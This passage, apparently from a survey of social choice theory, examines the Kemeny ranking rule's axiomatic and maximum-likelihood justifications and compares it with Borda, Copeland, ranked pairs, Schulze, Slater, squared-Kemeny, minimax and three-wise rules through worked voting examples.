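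Can, Pourpouneh and Storcken (2022), in *An axiomatic re-characterization of the Kemeny rule*, characterize the rule without using reinforcement. They prove that it is the only rule that is "unbiased, monotone, strongly tie-breaking, strongly gradual, and weighed tournamental", and that none of these five conditions follows from the others. Rejecting reinforcement is therefore not enough to dismiss every axiomatic argument for the rule.

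### The ranking most likely to be true

The second justification treats votes as evidence. Condorcet supposed that one of two alternatives really is better and that each voter is more likely to recognize it than not. If 100 voters are each right with probability 0.6, independently of one another, a 55–45 vote for a is about 58 times as probable if a is better as if b is better. Young extends this reasoning to rankings. He assumes that a true ranking exists and that each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is greater than one half. All judgements are independent across voters and pairs.

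With n voters and k alternatives, there are M = n × k(k−1)/2 judgements in total. If r is the true ranking, the number of correct judgements is r's total pairwise support, S(r), and the other M − S(r) are mistakes. So

probability of the votes if r is true = p^S(r) × (1 − p)^(M − S(r)).

Taking logarithms gives

M × log(1 − p) + S(r) × log(p/(1 − p)).

The first term is the same for every ranking. Since p is greater than one half, log(p/(1 − p)) is positive, so the expression is largest when S(r) is largest. The Kemeny orders are the rankings with the most support, so they make the observed votes most probable for any such p.

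If all rankings were equally likely before the vote, the Kemeny orders are also the most probable afterwards. The table applies this to Condorcet's cycle with 60 voters.

| Ranking | Support | Probability of being true if p = 0.6 | Probability of being true if p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCA | 104 | 82% | 27% |
| ABC | 100 | 16% | 23% |
| BAC | 94 | 1% | 18% |
| CAB | 86 | less than 1% | 13% |
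| CBA | 80 | less than 1% | 10% |
| ACB | 76 | less than 1% | 9% |

The value of p doesn't affect the order of the rows, but it does affect how confident we can be in the first row. If voters judge pairs only slightly better than chance, the most likely ranking is still probably wrong.

The argument also supports weighting votes when some voters are known to be more accurate than others. A voter who is right with probability pᵢ should get a weight of log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)). In Young's example of a central bank's committee, two members have been right 90 percent of the time and three members 60 percent. Each of the first two should therefore get about 5.4 times the weight of each of the others. Both together, or either one with two of the less accurate members, have a majority of the weight.

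### Cyclic judgements and the Mallows model

A voter who judges every pair independently can contradict herself, a point that Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, say the literature does not always mention. If the true ranking is abc and a voter judges each pair correctly with probability p, she places a above b, b above c and c above a with probability p × p × (1 − p), and produces the opposite cycle with probability p × (1 − p) × (1 − p). These sum to p(1 − p), so with p = 0.6 nearly a quarter of the voters would give cyclic answers. But voters in a Kemeny election submit rankings, so the model cannot accurately describe how they form their opinions.

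In 1957 the statistician Colin Mallows proposed a model that fixes this by discarding all cyclic answers and keeping the relative probabilities of the rest. The probability of a ballot is then proportional to θ raised to the power of its Kendall tau distance from the true ranking, where θ = (1 − p)/p. The constant of proportionality is the same for every true ranking, because renaming the alternatives turns one case into another. The probability of a profile is therefore proportional to θ raised to the power of its total distance from the true ranking. Since θ is less than 1, the Kemeny orders are again the most likely, and the probabilities in the table stay the same. Phung and Hamel also used this model to generate their random profiles.

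### When some pairs are easier to judge

Most judges find it easier to order the best and the worst skater than two skaters of similar ability. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon therefore let the probability of a correct judgement, p(d), rise with the number of places d between the two alternatives in the true ranking, but still assume that all judgements are independent. The most likely ranking then maximizes a weighted support, in which each vote for x over y has weight log(p(d)/(1 − p(d))) if the ranking puts x above y by d places.

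The resulting rule treats voters and alternatives equally and follows unanimous preferences, but it satisfies neither local independence nor Condorcet's principle. In the earlier example, where three voters ranked abc and two ranked bca, the Condorcet ranking was abc and the Borda ranking was bac. Let L₁ and L₂ be the weights of votes on pairs one and two places apart. Then abc has a weighted support of 8L₁ + 3L₂ and bac has 5L₁ + 5L₂, so bac is likelier whenever L₂ is more than 1.5 times L₁. If voters order adjacent alternatives correctly 60 percent of the time, bac is likelier once they order the top and bottom alternatives correctly more than about 65 percent of the time.

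Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, proved that if the weight is proportional to the number of places, the most likely ranking is the Borda ranking, with tied neighbours sharing a place. The proof uses the fact that swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes its weighted support by the difference in their Borda points. The maximum-likelihood argument therefore favours Kemeny over Borda only under particular assumptions about voters' errors.

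Kemeny's rule can still select the likeliest ranking when voters are more accurate on pairs that are further apart in the true ranking. In the Mallows model with p = 0.6 and three alternatives, voters order neighbours in the true ranking correctly 60 percent of the time and the top and bottom alternatives about 66 percent of the time. Kemeny's abc is still the likeliest ranking for the five voters. With the same two percentages in the model with independent judgements, bac is likelier. The models differ only in how a voter's mistakes on different pairs are related, and an organiser will rarely have enough data to tell which model fits better.

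Both models also assume that voters err independently. If the voters all rely on the same misleading report, a large majority is much weaker evidence than the formula implies.

### When there is no true ranking

Young argues that the idea of a correct answer suits many group decisions, though he admits that it may seem strange in an election. The members of a central bank may all want growth but disagree about which interest rate will achieve it. Voters choosing between more police, longer sentences and training for former prisoners may all want the policy that reduces crime most for the money. In such cases the alternatives have a true order, even if nobody can observe it at the time of the vote.

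If the voters want different things, there is no true order to estimate, and p has no meaning. Young then falls back on the axioms and on Kemeny's original idea of a compromise, the median of the submitted rankings. Both approaches lead to the same rule, which is convenient for a committee whose members disagree partly about facts and partly about values. But this agreement doesn't strengthen either argument where its own assumptions fail, so where values differ, the committee has to judge the axioms on their merits, without support from the probability calculation.

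### The likeliest winner

Even when all the assumptions hold, the top of the likeliest ranking need not be the alternative most likely to be best. Several different rankings can have the same alternative at the top, and their probabilities add up. For the five voters with abc and bca, and with p = 0.55 for every pair, the probabilities are:

| Alternative | Rankings with this alternative first | Probability of being best |
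|---|---|---|
| a | abc 29%, acb 11% | 40% |
| b | bac 24%, bca 20% | 44% |
| c | cab 9%, cba 7% | 16% |

When p is below about 0.59, the most likely ranking is abc, but b is more likely than a to be the best alternative. Above that value, a is both first in the most likely ranking and more likely than b to be the best.

Young proved that when p is close to one half, the alternative most likely to be best is the Borda winner. Near one half, the probability of a ranking rises almost linearly with its support, so we can compare alternatives by the average support of the rankings that put each one first. In every ranking that puts an alternative x first, all of x's pairwise votes count towards the support, and their sum is x's Borda score. Across these rankings, each pair that does not include x appears in both orders equally often, so these pairs add the same amount to the average for every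 x. The alternative with the highest Borda score therefore has the highest average support.

When p is close to 1 and there is only one Kemeny order, that order is more likely than all other rankings combined, so its top alternative is the most likely to be best. But a committee that needs only a winner, and whose members judge only slightly better than chance, has a statistical reason to use Borda's rule, even if it accepts every assumption in the argument for Kemeny's rule.

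### Ranking employers

In *A Discrimination Report Card*, Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) used the same mathematics to rank 97 large American employers by racial discrimination. Their data came from an experiment in which researchers sent about 84,000 fictitious job applications, each randomly assigned a distinctively Black or white name. The employers contacted Black applicants about 7 percent less often overall, but the estimate for any single firm was imprecise.

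For each pair of firms, Kline and colleagues used the data to estimate the probability that one discriminates more than the other, and used this probability in place of a share of the votes. If a ranking places firm i above firm j as the more biased, the probability of an error is the probability that j is more biased. Adding these probabilities over all pairs gives the expected number of misordered pairs, which has the same form as the total distance in Kemeny's rule. Minimizing this number differs from finding the most likely ranking, because the ranking with the fewest expected errors may not be the one most likely to be entirely correct.

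A complete ranking of 97 firms would have separated many that were indistinguishable in the data. Kline and colleagues therefore allowed ties and penalized a wrong order four times as heavily as they rewarded a correct one. For a single pair, this means ranking one firm above the other only if the probability of being right exceeds 80 percent. Applying this threshold to each pair separately can produce contradictions. Suppose the probability that firm 1 is more biased than firm 3 is 92 percent, and the probabilities that firm 1 is more biased than firm 2 and that firm 2 is more biased than firm 3 are each 76 percent. The threshold would tie firm 2 with both of the others but separate firms 1 and 3. An integer program resolves such conflicts by finding the consistent set of grades with the lowest expected loss. Here it gives firm 2 the same grade as one of the other two.

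When the calculation also used information about each firm's industry, it produced four grades. The five firms with the worst grade contacted white applicants an estimated 22 percent more often than Black applicants, while the gaps at the 11 firms with the best grade were very small. Kline and colleagues expected about 5 percent of all pairs to be in the wrong order. That figure depends on their statistical model, since nobody can observe the true levels of discrimination.

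## Choosing between Kemeny and other ranking rules

Ranking rules can disagree even about first place. In Truchon's profile with six skaters in a single block, two of the seven judges rank the skaters EABCDF, one EABCFD, two BFDCEA, one BDFCEA and one ACDFEB. Kemeny's rule puts E first, Borda's B, and Copeland's A.

Kemeny's rule puts E first because E loses only three pairwise votes, each by 4–3, so the order EABCDF overrules majorities with a total margin of 3. The best order with B first overrules a total margin of 5, and the best with A first overrules 6. Borda puts B first because B's 6–1 wins over C, D and F raise its score to 24 points, compared with 19 for E and 17 for A. Copeland puts A first because A has the most wins, and A's 4–3 wins count as much as B's 6–1 wins.

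If A and B withdraw, the remaining majorities form the ranking CDFE. E drops from first place to last, although no judge has changed the order of any two skaters. Local independence doesn't prevent this, because it covers only withdrawals from the ends of the ranking, and A and B were second and third.

Borda and Copeland share this apparently serious fault. Before the withdrawals, Borda ranks E second, ahead of C, D and F; afterwards it also gives CDFE, with 12, 11, 10 and 9 points. Copeland ties E with D, ahead of F, before the withdrawals and also puts E last afterwards. How serious the reversal is depends on what the votes mean. If the judges are estimating a true order, E's 6–1 win over A is indirect evidence about how E compares with the skaters A beat, and the withdrawals remove that evidence. If the votes express preferences, it is harder to explain to C why E ranked above C only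 while two other skaters were competing.

### Three more rules

Ranked pairs accepts majorities from the largest down and skips any that contradict those already accepted. Schulze's method ranks x above y if the strongest chain of majorities from x to y is stronger than the strongest chain from y to x, where a chain's strength is its smallest margin. Slater's rule selects the rankings that overrule the fewest majorities, regardless of their margins, so it is Kemeny's rule with every positive margin set to 1.

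For the six skaters, Slater's rule gives ABCDFE. This ranking overrules only two majorities, E's wins over A and B, and puts E, Kemeny's winner, last. Ranked pairs first accepts the four wins with a margin of 5. The other eleven wins all have a margin of 1, so the tie-breaking rule decides whether E or B comes first. Schulze's method leaves E and B tied for first.

The table compares the six rules. Participation refers only to the alternative in first place, and the entries for ranked pairs assume a suitable way of breaking ties between equal margins.

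| Rule | Extended Condorcet criterion | Reinforcement for rankings | Local independence | Independence of clones | Participation | Polynomial-time method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | no | no | none known |
| Borda | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Ranked pairs | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Schulze | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes |
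| Slater | yes | no | yes | no | no | none known |

### Merging groups and removing alternatives

Kemeny's rule, ranked pairs and Slater's rule never place an alternative directly below one it beats. This neighbour property guarantees the extended Condorcet criterion. Ranked pairs and Slater's rule therefore cannot satisfy reinforcement, because by Young and Levenglick's uniqueness theorem they would then be identical to Kemeny's rule. Borda satisfies reinforcement because the points from two groups add up.

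Copeland fails reinforcement with only eight voters. In one group, three voters rank abc, bca and cab respectively, and Copeland ties all three alternatives. In a second group, two voters rank acb, two bac and one cba. The majorities form a cycle in the other direction, and Copeland ties all three again. When the groups merge, a beats c while the other two pairs tie, so Copeland ranks the alternatives abc.

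One example shows that Schulze's method violates both reinforcement and local independence. Suppose a beats b by 11, b beats c by 9, c beats a by 7, a and b each beat d by 5, and d beats c by 3. Schulze's method gives the ranking abcd. It puts c above d because the chain from c through a to d has strength 5, while d's direct win over c has strength 3. But if only c and d remain, the method ranks d first, which violates local independence.

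Suppose that in a second group five voters rank abcd and four rank abdc. All the majorities in this group agree with abcd, so Schulze's method returns that ranking again. In the merged group, a and d each beat c by 2, and the majorities form the ranking abdc. Schulze's method therefore returns abdc for the merged group, although it returns abcd for each group separately.

Slater's rule, like Kemeny's, satisfies local independence because a better order for any consecutive stretch would improve the whole ranking. Ranked pairs satisfies it too. The rule skips a majority only when a chain of majorities it has already accepted puts the two alternatives in the opposite order, and that chain runs only through alternatives ranked between them. If both alternatives are in the stretch, the whole chain is too, so the rule still skips that majority after everything outside the stretch is removed.

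Truchon uses the six skaters to show that Borda fails, because the withdrawal of the top skater can reverse the order of two others. The full Borda ranking is BEACDF, with A ahead of C, but if B withdraws, C has 15 points and A only 13. Truchon shows that Copeland also fails, using another example with six alternatives. B has four wins, A has three and the others have two each, so B ranks first and A second. But A beats B, so A comes first when the other four withdraw.

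### Adding near-duplicates

Clones are a group of alternatives that every voter ranks consecutively. A rule is independent of clones if removing a clone changes neither whether an alternative outside the group wins nor whether some member of the group wins. In *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) credit the idea to Tideman, who recalled winning a grade-school election after nominating his opponent's best friend. They point out that clones are especially easy to produce when the alternatives are drafts of a text or versions of an AI model.

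Kemeny's rule is not independent of clones. Suppose four voters rank abc, six bca and five cab. Then a beats b by 3 votes, b beats c by 5 and c beats a by 7. The Kemeny order is bca, which overrules only a's win over b, the smallest of the three. Now replace a with two copies that every voter ranks side by side. Keeping b first would overrule both copies' wins over b, a total margin of 6, while putting c first and b last overrules only b's win over c, a margin of 5. The Kemeny order therefore becomes c, the two copies, b. A supporter of c could have changed the winner from b to c by nominating the second copy.

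Copeland and Slater fail on the same profile. Before a is copied, each alternative has one pairwise win, so Copeland ties all three, and Slater has three optimal rankings, each with a different winner. Afterwards, Copeland ties c and the more popular copy of a for first, and Slater's only optimal ranking starts with c, so b no longer wins under either rule.

*Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance* (2026) reports that Borda fails a clone condition, and a profile from earlier illustrates this. When three voters rank abc and two rank bca, c is a clone of b. Without c, a wins 3–2, but adding c to the ballot makes b the winner on Borda points.

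Ranked pairs and Schulze's method keep b first in the example with 15 voters. Neither rule adds up margins, so the second copy of a carries no extra weight. According to *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026), most well-studied rules based on rankings fail independence of clones, but exceptions include these two rules and instant-runoff voting. Ranked pairs also failed it until Zavist and Tideman refined the rule in 1989.

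Berker and colleagues add that participants have to believe in this protection, since someone who doesn't may still drop out of a race for fear of hurting a similar alternative. Ranked pairs has an advantage here. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) proves that it meets a stricter condition that Schulze's method fails. Ranked pairs works in rounds, accepting one majority at a time, whereas Schulze's method has no natural sequence of rounds.

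Independence of clones also leaves open which clone should win. Berker and colleagues therefore studied composition consistency, which requires a rule to choose the best groups of clones and then the best members within them. They found a variant of ranked pairs that does this for winners, but proved that no rule treating all voters equally can do it for full rankings.

### When it is better not to vote

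A rule satisfies participation if voting never gives voters a winner they like less than the one they would get by abstaining. Borda satisfies it because a ballot ranking x above y gives x more points than y, so adding that ballot cannot help y overtake x.

Under Kemeny's rule, voters can make their favourite lose by voting for it. In an earlier profile, z beats x by 3, w beats x by 5, x beats y by 7, and y beats z, y beats w and z beats w by 9 each. The Kemeny order yzwx overrules a margin of 7, and the runner-up xyzw overrules margins totalling 8. Suppose two voters are added, both with the ballot yxzw. They reduce x's margin over y by 2, so yzwx now overrules 5. They also reduce the margins of z and w over x by 2 each, so xyzw now overrules only 4. The winner is now x, whereas the two new voters' first choice, y, would have won if they had not voted.

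Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more alternatives, every rule that always puts a Condorcet winner first has this defect, however it breaks ties.

Let m be the margin of y's worst defeat, and suppose y beats x by at least m + 2. Then a rule with both properties cannot elect x. If it did, we could add m + 1 voters who rank x first and y second. These voters turn all of y's defeats into wins, and y still beats x. The rule must now elect y, the Condorcet winner, even though the new voters' favourite, x, was winning before they joined.

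The second step uses a profile of 15 voters, of whom three rank adcb, three adbc, five dbca and four bcad. The worst defeat of a is by 3 votes, that of d by 5 and that of b by 7. Since a beats d by 5, d beats b by 7 and b beats c by 9, the first step rules out d, b and c, so a wins. When four voters who rank cabd join, c beats a by 7 and has a worst defeat of 5, which rules out a. Similarly, b beats c by 5 and has a worst defeat of 3, which rules out c. The winner must then be b or d, and the four new voters prefer a to both.

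This failure matters little in practice for a fixed panel of judges, who cannot stay away. It is a more serious objection in an open election, where the organisers want people to turn out.

### How far the results can diverge

Saari and Merlin showed that Borda never ranks the top alternative of a Kemeny order below the bottom one. If the top alternative's margins over all the others summed to a negative number, moving it to last place would lower the total distance to the ballots. Its Borda score is therefore at least average, and by the same reasoning the bottom alternative's score is at most average. Saari and Merlin state that the top alternative always scores strictly higher, but the ballots abc, bca and cab are an exception, since Borda ties all three alternatives.

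Their converse claim, that Kemeny's rule always ranks the Borda winner above the Borda loser, is true for three alternatives, apart from ties, but false in general. Suppose five voters rank abcdef and four rank dfebac. The five voters form a majority on every pair, so the Kemeny order is abcdef, with c above d. Borda puts d first and c last, with scores of 30 for d, 29 for a, 28 for b, 17 for e, 16 for f and 15 for c.

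Apart from these two claims, Saari and Merlin found no restriction on which Kemeny and Borda rankings can occur together. For any other rule that awards points for places, such as counting only first places, there is no restriction, so the result can be the exact reverse of the Kemeny order. With only three alternatives and no tied majorities, Copeland either agrees with Kemeny or ties all three.

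These results describe what can happen but don't measure the size of the gap. *A Borda measure for social choice functions* (Le Breton and Truchon, 1997) measures it by comparing the Borda score of the alternative a rule selects with the highest Borda score, in the profile where the rule does worst. In the skating example, Kemeny's winner, E, has 79 percent of the points of Borda's winner, B, while Copeland's winner, A, has 71 percent. Truchon reports that Kemeny's rule did best on this measure among the rules that respect Condorcet's criterion, and almost twice as well as Copeland's with 20 skaters and nine judges. This gives someone torn between Borda and Condorcet a reason to choose Kemeny over Copeland, but a worst-case figure is a poor guide to ordinary votes. In the Olympic data, Kemeny and Borda differed on fewer than three pairs per competition on average.

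### What defenders of each rule argue

Saari and Merlin defend Borda with the example of three voters who submit abc, bca and cab. Each alternative is first, second and third once, so in their view these ballots should cancel out, as they do under Borda. They don't cancel out in pairwise majorities, because a group in which some people have cyclic preferences could produce the same majorities. Saari and Merlin conclude that Kemeny's rule does not make full use of the fact that every voter submitted a consistent ranking.

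In one of their profiles, six voters rank abc, three bac, five bca and five cab. The Kemeny order is abc and the Borda ranking is bac. If we remove five ballots each of abc, bca and cab, one abc and three bac remain, and both rules give bac. Removing these 15 ballots, which supposedly cancel out, therefore changes the Kemeny winner from a to b.

A defender of Kemeny can deny that the three ballots abc, bca and cab cancel out. Their total distance is 4 from each of those rankings but 5 from each of the other three, including bac. If voters make independent errors about a true order, the three ballots together are evidence against bac. The dispute is therefore still about whether pairwise votes contain information beyond the candidates' positions on the ballots.

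Saari and Merlin also object that the Kemeny rule is unstable. Suppose 400 voters rank abc, 400 cab and 200 bca. There are two Kemeny orders, abc and cab. If one of the 200 bca voters switches to abc, abc becomes the only Kemeny order and c is last. If that voter switches to cab instead, cab becomes the only Kemeny order and c is first. The Borda ranking is acb in every case. A committee that announces a Kemeny order should therefore also look for very different rankings with nearly the same total distance.

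Copeland's rule, too, treats a cycle as uninformative, but it uses majorities instead of ballots. Truchon cites a characterisation by Henriet whose distinctive condition is that reversing every majority in a cycle leaves the ranking unchanged. The rule is also easy to compute and explain, but it ignores margins even when they are known, which is why E's 6–1 win over A counted for so little. Slater's rule also ignores margins, but it picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. It makes most sense where there are no meaningful margins, for example when each pair of teams plays a single match and only the winner is recorded.

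Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs differ on whether several small majorities can outweigh a larger one. In the profile with w, x, y and z, before the two added alternatives, Kemeny's rule reverses a majority with a margin of 7 to keep those with margins of 3 and 5. Ranked pairs keeps the majority of 7 and gives the ranking xyzw. Because Kemeny's rule adds margins, it satisfies reinforcement and finds the most likely ranking in the simple error model, but a duplicate alternative can also change its result.

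Okumura argues for ranked pairs and Schulze's method without adding majorities together. A group could count only majorities above some threshold, such as 60 or 65 percent, but any choice of threshold is arbitrary. Suppose 70 percent prefer a to b, 66 percent prefer b to c and 64 percent prefer c to a, while 60 percent prefer each of these to d. A threshold of 65 percent ranks a above b and b above c, but allows d to come first. A threshold of 55 percent puts d last but leaves a, b and c in a cycle. Okumura therefore applies every threshold from one half upwards, sets aside the majorities that form cycles at each one, and looks for a ranking that respects every majority left at any threshold. In this example, abcd is the only such ranking. Ranked pairs and Schulze's method always return a ranking of this kind.

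In *The Schulze Method of Voting*, Schulze (2018) argues that a good method overrules as few voters as possible, and applies this principle to the winner's worst defeat. The older minimax rule elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest, but it can choose one from outside the Smith set and is vulnerable to clones. Schulze's method corrects both faults and still chose the same winner as minimax in more than 90 percent of simulated elections, regardless of the number of alternatives.

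This argument applies to winners but not to the rest of the ranking. In the example where Schulze's method gives abcd, that ranking overrules d's win over c, although no other majority requires doing so. Ranked pairs gives abdc, which overrules only c's win over a.

Schulze's method has a longer record of practical use than ranked pairs. Schulze counts more than 200 organisations that use it, including the software project Debian and the Spanish city of Silla, with over four million members in total. Speed is hardly a reason to choose between the two methods. A million elections with 200 alternatives took about three minutes with Schulze's method and 73 minutes with ranked pairs, but even the slower time is about four thousandths of a second per election. *Single-Winner Voting with Alliances* (2024) names Schulze's method and ranked pairs as the only well-established rules that satisfy Condorcet's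 criterion, are independent of clones and never make an alternative do worse because it moved up on a ballot.

### Matching the rule to the task

It helps to check first whether the majorities form a ranking. If they do, the five rules in the table other than Borda all return that ranking, so the only choice is between following the majorities and following Borda's points. If the majorities contain a cycle, the choice among those five rules affects only the order within blocks.

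Kemeny's rule is most suitable when a fixed panel ranks a fixed list and the votes are evidence about a common question. Its two main failures do little harm there, because nobody can add a duplicate to the list or gain by abstaining. Reinforcement and the likelihood argument also matter most in this setting. The organisers still need blocks small enough to solve exactly, or an approximation whose error they can bound.

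If anyone can nominate alternatives, ranked pairs is the safer way to produce a full ranking. It resists clones, needs no difficult search, and keeps the remaining alternatives in the same order when others are removed from the top or bottom of the ranking. However, two groups with the same ranking may get a different one when they merge. An organisation that only needs a winner has less reason to prefer ranked pairs to Schulze's method, for which tested software and precedents already exist.

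Borda is the best choice when turnout is voluntary, only first place matters, and the organisers want a result that voters can check by adding up points. Organisers who use it should control nominations carefully, because adding a single clone can change the winner.

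## Replacing the sum of pairwise disagreements with another objective

If more than half the voters submit the same ranking, that ranking is the only Kemeny order. A majority agrees with it on every pair, so it is the Condorcet ranking, and the remaining voters cannot change the result. For example, if 60 voters rank four alternatives abcd and 40 rank them dcba, Kemeny's rule returns abcd. It would still return abcd if the split were 51 to 49, but would switch to dcba if 51 of the 100 voters submitted that ranking instead.

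Such complete control is reasonable if the voters are estimating a true order, since sixty identical answers are strong evidence. It is less reasonable if every ballot should have some influence. Lederer, Peters and Wąs (2024), in *The Squared Kemeny Rule for Averaging Rankings*, imagine a hotel website whose user gives a weight of 60 percent to price, 30 percent to reviews and 10 percent to location. Kemeny's rule sorts the hotels by price alone. A hiring committee whose members represent different parts of a department has a similar problem.

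One remedy keeps the Kendall tau distance but combines the voters' distances differently. In the example, the two ballots disagree on all six pairs, so a ranking at distance x from abcd is at distance 6 − x from dcba.

| x | Number of rankings | Average distance | Average squared distance | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.4 | 14.4 | 6 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.6 | 10.6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 2.8 | 8.8 | 4 |
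| 3 | 6 | 3.0 | 9.0 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 4 |

Kemeny's rule picks x = 0, minimizing the squares picks x = 2, and minimizing the largest distance picks x = 3.

### The squared Kemeny rule

The squared Kemeny rule is the "mean" that Kemeny considered alongside the plain sum. If a share w of the voters submit one ranking, the others submit a second, and the two differ on D pairs, the rule minimizes

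w × x² + (1 − w) × (D − x)².

This expression is smallest at x = (1 − w) × D, or at the nearest whole number if that is a fraction. In the example, 0.4 × 6 = 2.4, so the resulting ranking disagrees with the larger group on two pairs and with the smaller group on four. The share of disputed pairs on which the ranking agrees with each group is that group's share of the voters, up to rounding.

Lederer and colleagues proved that the squared Kemeny rule is the only rule that satisfies this proportionality property together with neutrality, reinforcement and a continuity condition, by which a group with a large enough share of the votes can determine the result. The theorem parallels Young and Levenglick's but replaces their Condorcet condition with proportionality.

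With more than two different ballots, the squared rule still behaves much like an average. Lederer and colleagues ranked 25 cities with a weight of 40 percent on income per person, 30 percent on air quality and 30 percent on sunshine. Kemeny's top five were the five richest cities, in order of income. Two of them, Zurich and Dublin, are among the five least sunny, and the squared rule replaced them with Toronto and Dubai. In simulations with eight alternatives and 50 voters, Lederer and colleagues found the group of each size that was furthest from each rule's ranking. For groups of up to about 80 percent of the voters, that distance was on average smaller under the squared rule than under Kemeny.

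This objective violates the extended Condorcet criterion, which permits only abcd for the sixty and forty voters. Any rule that gives the forty voters two of the six pairs must violate it too, because it overrules the majority on both pairs even though the majorities contain no cycle.

The pairwise margins also no longer determine the result. If forty of the abcd voters and all forty dcba voters leave, every margin stays the same, but the twenty remaining voters all want abcd, and the squared rule now returns it. The rule leaves open which pairs the minority should win. With the original voters, the five optimal rankings are acdb, adbc, badc, bcad and cabd, which differ even in who comes first.

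The proportionality is also incomplete. Lederer (2025), in *Proportional Representation in Rank Aggregation*, asks that the result agree with a ranking submitted by a given share of the voters on at least that share of all pairs, rounded down. Suppose 10 percent of the voters rank abcde, and 30 percent each rank aedcb, bedca and cdeba. The result should agree with the first group on at least one of the ten pairs, but the squared rule returns edcba, the reverse of that group's ranking. Swapping a and b in the result would meet the requirement for this group and raise the average squared distance only from 20.2 to 20.4.

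Lederer proposes instead the Proportional Sequential Borda rule, which always meets this standard. It divides a budget of one unit per pair of alternatives among the voters and fills the ranking from the top. In each round it picks the alternative with the most Borda points, weighting each voter's points by their remaining budget. It then deducts one unit for each alternative still unranked, taking from voters in proportion to the points they gave the chosen alternative, up to what each has left.

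In the example, the sixty voters start with 3.6 units and the forty with 2.4. Alternative a wins the first round, which reduces the sixty voters' budget by 3 units to 0.6. Then d wins, which reduces the forty voters' budget by 2 units to 0.4. With these budgets, b beats c, so the result is adbc, one of the squared rule's five rankings.

This takes only a few rounds of addition, whereas the squared rule is NP-hard even with four equally weighted ballots. Lederer and colleagues could still compute it reasonably quickly for up to 80 alternatives with three to five different ballots. A Kemeny order's average squared distance is at most twice the minimum, but they warn against using it as a substitute. In the example, the Kemeny order is well within that bound, with an average of 14.4 against a minimum of 8.8, yet it gives the forty voters no influence.

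### Minimizing the largest distance

The maximum-distance rule selects the rankings that minimize the distance to the furthest voter. Bachmaier, Brandenburg and colleagues describe its aim as avoiding discrimination against any single voter, and compare it to finding the smallest ball that encloses a set of points. For the sixty and forty voters, the rule returns all six rankings at distance 3 from both ballots.

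The rule would return the same six rankings if 99 voters ranked abcd and one ranked dcba, because the largest distance depends on which ballots occur, not on how many voters submit them. It therefore violates the extended Condorcet criterion even when the majorities are 99–1. The rule is a poor choice for a large electorate, where one eccentric ballot can pull the result halfway towards itself. It is better suited to a small group whose members must all accept the result, such as three partners.

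Reinforcement also fails. A single voter with the ranking adcb gets adcb as the result, and adcb is also one of the six optimal rankings for the other hundred voters. If that voter joins them, reinforcement requires adcb to be the only result, but cadb remains optimal because it is at distance 3 from abcd and dcba and only 2 from adcb.

*Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) studies a similar aim for groups that answer several logically connected questions. It shows that no rule can always both do the best for the least satisfied member and make the members as equally satisfied as possible. Protecting the worst-off voter can therefore conflict with treating voters equally, although the two aims agree in the example with abcd and dcba.

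With two different ballots, the rule is easy to compute. We start from one ballot, swap neighbours to move towards the other, and stop halfway. *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* proves that with three ballots, deciding whether some ranking lies within a given distance of all of them is NP-complete, even when every two of the ballots are equally far apart. In the profiles used for that proof, every ranking that minimizes the largest distance is also a Kemeny order.

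By the triangle inequality, any ballot's largest distance to another ballot is at most twice the smallest largest distance that any ranking can achieve. But in the example, abcd meets this bound with a largest distance of 6, so the bound does not protect the minority at all.

### Comparing the winners of larger sets

Another objective keeps the plain sum but replaces the Kendall tau distance. Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, count disagreements about the top alternative in every set of up to k alternatives. Setting k = 2 gives Kemeny's rule, and setting k = 3 gives the three-wise rule, in which every set of three counts as much as every pair.

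Disagreements near the top of a ranking add more to the 3-wise distance than those near the bottom. Swapping the first two alternatives of abcd changes the top of {a, b}, {a, b, c} and {a, b, d}, so it adds 3. Swapping the last two changes only the top of {c, d}, so it adds 1. This weighting answers the objection that Kemeny's distance treats all parts of a ranking alike. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, argue that the lower places deserve less weight because voters often order their favourites carefully and the rest more or less at random.

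However, the rule does not help the forty voters in the running example. In every set, the sixty voters choose the alternative ranked highest in abcd, so abcd has the fewest disagreements on each set separately. Any majority with identical ballots still determines the whole ranking in the same way.

When no ranking has a majority, the three-wise rule can reject a Condorcet winner. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate this with an example from Baldiga and Green, in which 49 voters rank abc, 48 rank cba and three rank bca. Alternative b beats a by 51–49 and c by 52–48, and c beats a by 51–49, so the Condorcet ranking is bca. However, only three voters rank b first.

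| Ranking | Disagreements on pairs | Disagreements on {a, b, c} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| bca | 146 | 97 | 243 |
| bac | 148 | 97 | 245 |
| abc | 150 | 51 | 201 |
| cba | 150 | 52 | 202 |
| cab | 152 | 52 | 204 |
| acb | 154 | 51 | 205 |

Pairwise comparisons favour bca by a few votes, but any ranking with b first disagrees with 97 voters about the top choice among all three, so the three-wise rule returns abc. Baldiga and Green argue that a small loss of agreement on pairs can be worth a large gain in agreement about first place. But abc puts the Condorcet loser first and has only one fewer disagreement than its exact reverse, cba. If c, which is ranked last, withdraws, the rule ranks b above a. The three-wise rule therefore violates local independence as well as the extended Condorcet criterion.

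The three-wise rule satisfies a weaker form of the criterion. *Optimal majority rules and quantitative Condorcet properties of setwise Kemeny voting schemes* proves that the rule follows the blocks of a Condorcet partition if at least three quarters of voters support each majority preference between blocks. Two-thirds majorities are not enough, even to guarantee that a Condorcet winner is ranked first. The rule still satisfies reinforcement and always follows unanimous preferences.

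Using larger sets can reduce the number of tied optimal rankings. For 18 alternatives and 50 nearly random ballots, Gilbert and colleagues found an average of about 20 optimal rankings using only pairs, four using sets of up to nine alternatives, and 1.5 using sets of every size.

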